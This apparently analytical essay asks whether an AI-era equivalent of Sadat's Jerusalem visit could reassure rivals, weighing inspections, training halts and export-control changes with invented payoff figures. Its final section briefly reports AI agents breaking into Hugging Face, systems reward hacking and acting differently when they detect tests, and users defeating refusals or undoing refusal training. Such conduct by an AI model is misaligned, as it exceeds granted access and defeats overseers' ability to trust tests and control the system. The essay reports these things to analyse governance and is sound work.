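*Decoding Intentions* (2023), an early study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. A government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. It can sink costs in testing facilities or a licensing system for algorithms. Instalment costs include keeping accounts of how data centres use their AI chips. Reducible costs include investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

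A government that meant to deceive its rivals could still adopt most of these measures. If it wanted to win an AI race, it would want good testing facilities and models it could understand anyway, so paying for them would reveal little about its intentions. Chip accounting is more promising because it would make a secret project harder to hide. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if he fails to keep his word. That definition fits tied-hands signals better than Sadat's visit, which would have harmed him in some way even if he never broke a promise.

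In a case study on companies that release language models, the report counted a delay by Anthropic as an instalment cost. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. Competitors could have doubted that the delay was a real cost, since a company whose product was not ready would also have waited.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raised two other open questions: what different voluntary commitments would cost a developer, and whether anyone could build AI models in a way that signals non-aggression. Writers on AI diplomacy tend to look for precedents in the Cold War. *Decoding Intentions* mentions the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* used Cold War history to interpret Trump's trip to Beijing. Comparing AI diplomacy with Sadat's visit goes beyond this literature and rests on signaling theory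 rather than on evidence from AI.

### The argument that AI has no such gesture

The sceptical argument has six premises:

1. A rival cannot easily see an AI capability, and its owner can easily copy it.
2. A government or company that pauses can start again in secret.
3. Neither side is withholding any one thing that corresponds to recognition.
4. Companies hold much of the capability, so a political leader cannot give it up.
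5. AI changes faster than rivals can learn to trust each other.
6. Each side may fear losing the lead more than it fears an attack.

Some of these are stronger than others, and a gesture could survive one or two of them.

### Seeing a capability and checking a pause

Anyone with a television could see Sadat in Jerusalem, but a gesture involving an AI model is harder to observe because the model is a file on a computer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. A dishonest rival could also delete a dangerous model in front of witnesses and keep a copy.

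A gesture has to be visible, but it need not reveal all of the sender's capabilities. Sadat's visit did not show Israelis how many tanks Egypt had. If the gesture consists of giving up some capability, however, the rival needs to know how much the sender has kept.

Chips are easier to find than models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. An inspector would have to confirm that a government is using its declared data centres as it claims and has no undeclared ones. The paper describes six sources of evidence: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

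Governments could begin using whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation. The technical methods need much more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until that research is done. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about the near future, because they think physical inspections of data centres can often make up for missing technology. Counting chips may not work for ever, though. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build extremely powerful systems on widely available hardware.

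A pause in training is also easier to undo than a visit. Sadat could not take back his appearance in the Knesset, but a company can stop a training run, save the partly trained model and resume the next day in another building. The limits on forces in Sinai were reversible too, but observers would have seen Egypt break them.

A pause therefore needs monitors who stay. If the host expels them, as Nasser expelled UN troops in 1967, the rival at least gets a warning. Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of cheating, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

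An inspector with enough access to check a training run may also have enough to steal the model. Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices that both sides examine beforehand and that analyse the data without revealing it. Many of these devices do not exist yet. Until they do, a host has to choose between showing a rival too little to convince it and showing it enough to help it catch up.

### Nothing quite like recognition

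Sadat could recognise Israel in one afternoon without weakening his army. But the United States and China already recognise each other, and neither is withholding any one concession that would settle their rivalry over AI.

Lifting the American controls on advanced chips comes closest to a comparable gesture, since a president could order it. But China can make some chips of its own, and American chips would strengthen its AI programme, whereas Sadat's recognition gave Israel no weapons.

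A promise about survival might be a better parallel. Many Israelis feared that the Arab states would never accept Israel's existence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a similar fear about AI, that the United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to threaten its rivals' survival. Such an advantage would give it enough power to get its way over every rival indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, but a government that expected it might attack before the United States gained the advantage.

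Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use its power in this way. They suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents in which developers define how an AI system should behave. But they note that the United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Sadat's recognition of Israel was new, whereas an American president who repeated the old promise would have to add something that made it harder to break.

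### Companies and their governments

Sadat could recognise Israel on his own authority, but Trump could not slow American AI simply by flying to Beijing. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* points out that private industry developed American AI to its present level. Companies may also think about costs differently from governments, according to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*.

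But governments have a great deal of power over AI companies, because they can regulate them, restrict their exports and buy from them. Patell and Guest cite American defence awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. A president could bring the heads of these companies with him and have them make their own commitments in front of the rival. *Decoding Intentions* supports something like this, arguing that messages from public and private leaders can be more credible when they match.

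A rival may not distinguish between the company and the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. If Chinese officials still think this way, they might see an American company's restraint as American restraint. They might also see another company's new model as proof that Washington was cheating.

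Unlike a president, the head of OpenAI can halt OpenAI's training directly, but he cannot halt Google's, so he has less to offer a rival government. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. A company's gesture is most likely to matter if its government stops other companies from exploiting it.

### Whether trust can keep up

Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty sixteen months after the visit, and Israel took another three years to leave Sinai. AI companies now replace their best models within months. By the time a rival believed an assurance about one model, the developer might already have replaced that model with a more powerful one.

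Patell and Guest describe two ways an honest assurance could stop being reliable. A government may become so powerful that it no longer cares about a penalty that would deter it today. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because great power tempts the current ones.

In a simple model, a rival will accept only a limited risk that the other side's intentions change. Let p be the chance that a peaceful government turns aggressive once it has a decisive advantage, c the rival's losses from a preventive war, and V its losses if the other side dominated it. The rival refrains from attacking only if p is no higher than c/V. If c is 3 and V is 15 (invented values), it attacks when p is above 0.20, however sincere the present leader is.

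Israelis had a similar worry about Sadat's successors, and the treaty dealt with it through outside observers and limits on forces. Limits on chips or electricity could likewise outlast any particular AI model. An assurance may not have to last very long, because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival who expects to catch up needs to feel safe only until it has caught up.

The speed of AI development also favors a bold act over Osgood's small steps. In the earlier example, matching the visit required thirteen small steps, which could easily take longer than one generation of AI models. Sudden danger can make governments move faster too. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, though no government can plan on such a shock.

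### The fear of falling behind

Israelis wanted to know whether Egypt would attack them. A government in an AI race may worry more about coming second than about being attacked, and its rival's peaceful intentions would not remove that worry. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls breakaway technological dominance the default ambition of many leaders invested in the US-China contest.

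*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula. A country's security U is its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by ψ, the intensity of the rivalry:

U = m(own) − ψ·m(rival).

Suppose both countries start with a capability of 10 and ψ is 1, so each has a security of 0. If one pauses while the other reaches 14, the security of the country that paused falls to −4. The paper concludes that both will cut safety work to the minimum to move faster. Since the formula leaves out what the rival wants, no gesture of peace could make a pause safe.

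Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman disagree in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that each country does best if both hold back. They call this a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The payoffs below are invented, and 4 is a country's best result.

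| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country races even if it is sure that its rival will hold back, so a peaceful gesture from the rival would not change its choice. In the trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will too. A gesture that raised its estimate from 30% to 60% would lead it to hold back instead of racing.

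Which of these games a government is playing depends partly on how seriously it takes the dangers. Rendall and colleagues think that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race, and see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also makes a case that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A government that doubts the danger will want to race, and its own scientists are more likely to change its mind than a visitor from the rival country.

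A state's sacrifice might not reassure even a rival government that wanted reassurance. In Patell and Guest's model, a state on its way to a decisive advantage makes a sacrifice in the hope that its rival will not attack first. If the sacrifice works, a restrained state avoids a war, while an aggressive state also gets to dominate its rival.

Suppose either state would lose 3 in the war and domination is worth 10 to the aggressive one. The restrained state would accept a loss of up to 3 to gain its rival's trust, and the aggressive state would accept up to 13. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore deter the restrained one too, so sunk and instalment costs cannot separate the two types in this model. In the separating condition, this means that Gd is larger than Gp and both types lose the same amount by making the gesture.

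Patell and Guest allow that reassurance could still work in some cases. If the penalty for breaking its promise were large enough, even an aggressive state would leave its advantage unused, although its rival still would not know whether the state was aggressive. Their result also assumes the hardest case, in which the state is certain to gain the advantage. A modest signal might be enough to keep a rival from attacking if the rival doubts that the United States could gain the advantage or would use it.

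The model also assumes that what the state gives up to make the gesture does not slow it down. A state that gave up computing power it needed would be less likely to gain the advantage. Sadat's loss of his allies had a similar effect.

### Four acts and what they would cost a deceiver

The following examples of AI gestures use invented figures. The chance q that the rival responds with restraint is 0.5. That restraint is worth 10 to a peaceful sender and 12 to a deceiver, who would use the time to get further ahead. A peaceful sender will therefore accept a loss of up to 5 to make the gesture, and a deceiver will accept a loss of up to 6.

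| Act | Cost to a peaceful sender | Cost to a deceiver | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit inspectors to a data centre the host chooses | 2 | 2 | No |
| Admit inspectors to a data centre the rival chooses | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Shut down a computing cluster, with spare chips elsewhere | 4 | 3 | No |
| Shut down a computing cluster, with no spare chips | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Halt a training run for five weeks, with a hidden run elsewhere | 5 | 3.75 | No |
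| Halt a training run for five weeks, with no hidden run | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Lift export controls on second-tier chips | −1 | 1 | No |
| Lift export controls on the best chips | 4 | 8 | Yes |

How well the inspection, the shutdown and the halt signal peaceful intent depends on whether a deceiver could work somewhere else. The rival also has to know whether that is possible, so these gestures depend heavily on verification.

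### Inspectors in a data centre

Xi could invite American inspectors into one of China's most important data centres, or Trump could invite Chinese inspectors into an American one, and greet them at the door in front of cameras. Of the four acts, this would look most like Sadat's visit, because a leader would be publicly showing a rival something his country had always guarded. Some of his own officials would probably object, as Fahmy did.

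Either type of sender would lose some secrets by inviting a rival in. If the host picks the building, a deceiver loses nothing more, because he can keep his secret project somewhere else. If the rival can pick any large data centre at short notice, the deceiver may be caught. In the table, he has a 0.40 chance of exposure and would lose 15 if exposed, so he expects to lose 6 in addition to the 2 for lost secrets. The chance of exposure must be above about 0.27 to deter him from making the invitation.

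Inspectors could count the chips, measure the electricity and, with enough access, check what the machines were running, but they could not rule out an undisclosed data centre elsewhere. A dishonest host might therefore reassure a rival by showing it a harmless site. Dishonest inspectors could do more damage, by stealing a model or learning how to sabotage the site. A leader who accepted that risk would make a stronger impression but would have trouble persuading his security services to allow the visit.

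### Shutting down a cluster or halting a run

If the computing power could not be replaced, a deceiver would lose more than a peaceful sender by shutting down a large cluster, because he would need that power to get ahead. But a deceiver with spare chips could move the work to them, and he might also choose an ageing cluster that he was about to close anyway.

The rival could use power readings and satellite images to check that the cluster had stopped, and its inspectors could watch workers destroy the chips. Finding out where the work had gone would be much harder. If the rival responded by shutting down a cluster of its own and the sender had cheated, the rival would lose computing power that could take a long time to rebuild.

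The sender might also get less for his sacrifice than he hoped. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports experiments in which receivers did not give way as senders expected, even though the senders had incurred sunk costs to send the signal.

As an alternative to destroying chips, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. A peaceful sender would lose little, while a deceiver would lose the chips as soon as it acted. But a state with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, or have become so rich that it no longer needed them.

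The longer a sender halts a training run, the more it loses. In the table, a peaceful sender loses 1 for each week and a deceiver loses 1.5, because the deceiver cares more about the lead. A halt can tell the two apart only if it lasts more than four weeks, so that the deceiver refuses it, and no more than five, so that the peaceful sender accepts it. If the deceiver can continue at half speed elsewhere, it loses only 0.75 a week. It would then refuse only a halt of more than eight weeks, which a peaceful sender would also refuse, so no halt would tell them apart.

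Outside monitors could confirm that the training run had stopped, which OpenAI's rivals could not confirm during its pauses in 2026. But the monitors could not easily tell whether it had been the company's most important run, or whether researchers were still improving their methods. If the rival halted its own run in response, a company that cheated would gain several weeks on it, perhaps enough to take the lead in a close race. The rival could limit this loss by restarting when it discovered the cheating. A halt on those terms would resemble Kennedy's pause in nuclear testing more than Sadat's visit.

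### Lifting an export control

Only the United States could make this gesture, since the chip controls are its own, but China could do something similar with its controls on rare earths. Beijing could check the American gesture more easily than the other acts, by ordering chips and counting the ones that arrived. As with the H200 sales, a deceptive sender would also lose more from it than a peaceful one.

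However, the United States would earn money from the sales. Nvidia made $17 billion in China in one year, compared with more than $61 billion in the United States, and Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy attributes the gap largely to export controls. In the table, the lost lead from selling second-tier chips subtracts 1 from a peaceful sender's payoff and 3 from a deceiver's, while the sales add 2 to each. The peaceful sender therefore gains 1 overall, and the deceiver loses only 1. With the best chips, the lost lead subtracts 6 and 10, so the sales no longer make up for it.

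Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of the controls, including the permission to sell H200 chips, as a sign that the American government has not consistently been racing. Officials in Beijing could instead conclude that Washington loosened them because Nvidia wanted the business. The loosening also does not seem to have slowed the competition. In a February essay, Goldman Sachs (2026) wrote that the technology race was accelerating even though both countries had relaxed controls on chips or rare earths.

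If China exploited the gesture, the United States could stop future sales but could not recall chips already delivered. A hostile China could use those chips to overtake the United States or to develop weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of the blanket bans. With such checks, the United States could sell more chips at less risk. But China would also learn less about American intentions from the sales, because an American government that wanted to hold China back would risk less by selling.

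### What a leader's sincerity cannot settle

Sadat could promise that Egypt's army would not attack because the army obeyed him. A leader who promises restraint in AI may be just as sincere but wrong about what his country's AI systems will do. These systems can do things their developers did not order, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Rendall and colleagues treat the loss of human control as a separate danger from losing the race or starting a war. Two governments that trusted each other completely would still face it. During training, developers reward an AI system for certain results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. The most advanced systems can often detect when people are testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

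Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 0.50 chance that American leaders are sincere about restraint and a 0.70 chance that they can keep their AI systems under control. If these are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.35. A gesture that raised his belief in the leaders' sincerity to 0.90 would raise the combined chance to 0.63. No such gesture could raise it above 0.70, because even complete trust in the leaders' sincerity would not remove his doubts about their control of the systems.

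To reduce those doubts, he would need evidence about the systems themselves, such as test results that his own experts could check. Baker and colleagues list confirming test results as one of the tasks of verification. He would learn less from a passed test, though, if the system could detect that it was being tested.

He would also learn little from a developer's written rules for its system. Patell and Guest describe getting a system to reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved technical problem. Users have often got systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. A system that follows the rules may also help build a successor that doesn't follow them.

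During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose similarly sharing research on how to control AI, and argue that this would signal cooperative intentions. The signal would be weak. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so even a hostile government would have reason to share what it knew. But the research could make a rival's systems safer even if the rival did not trust the government that sent it.
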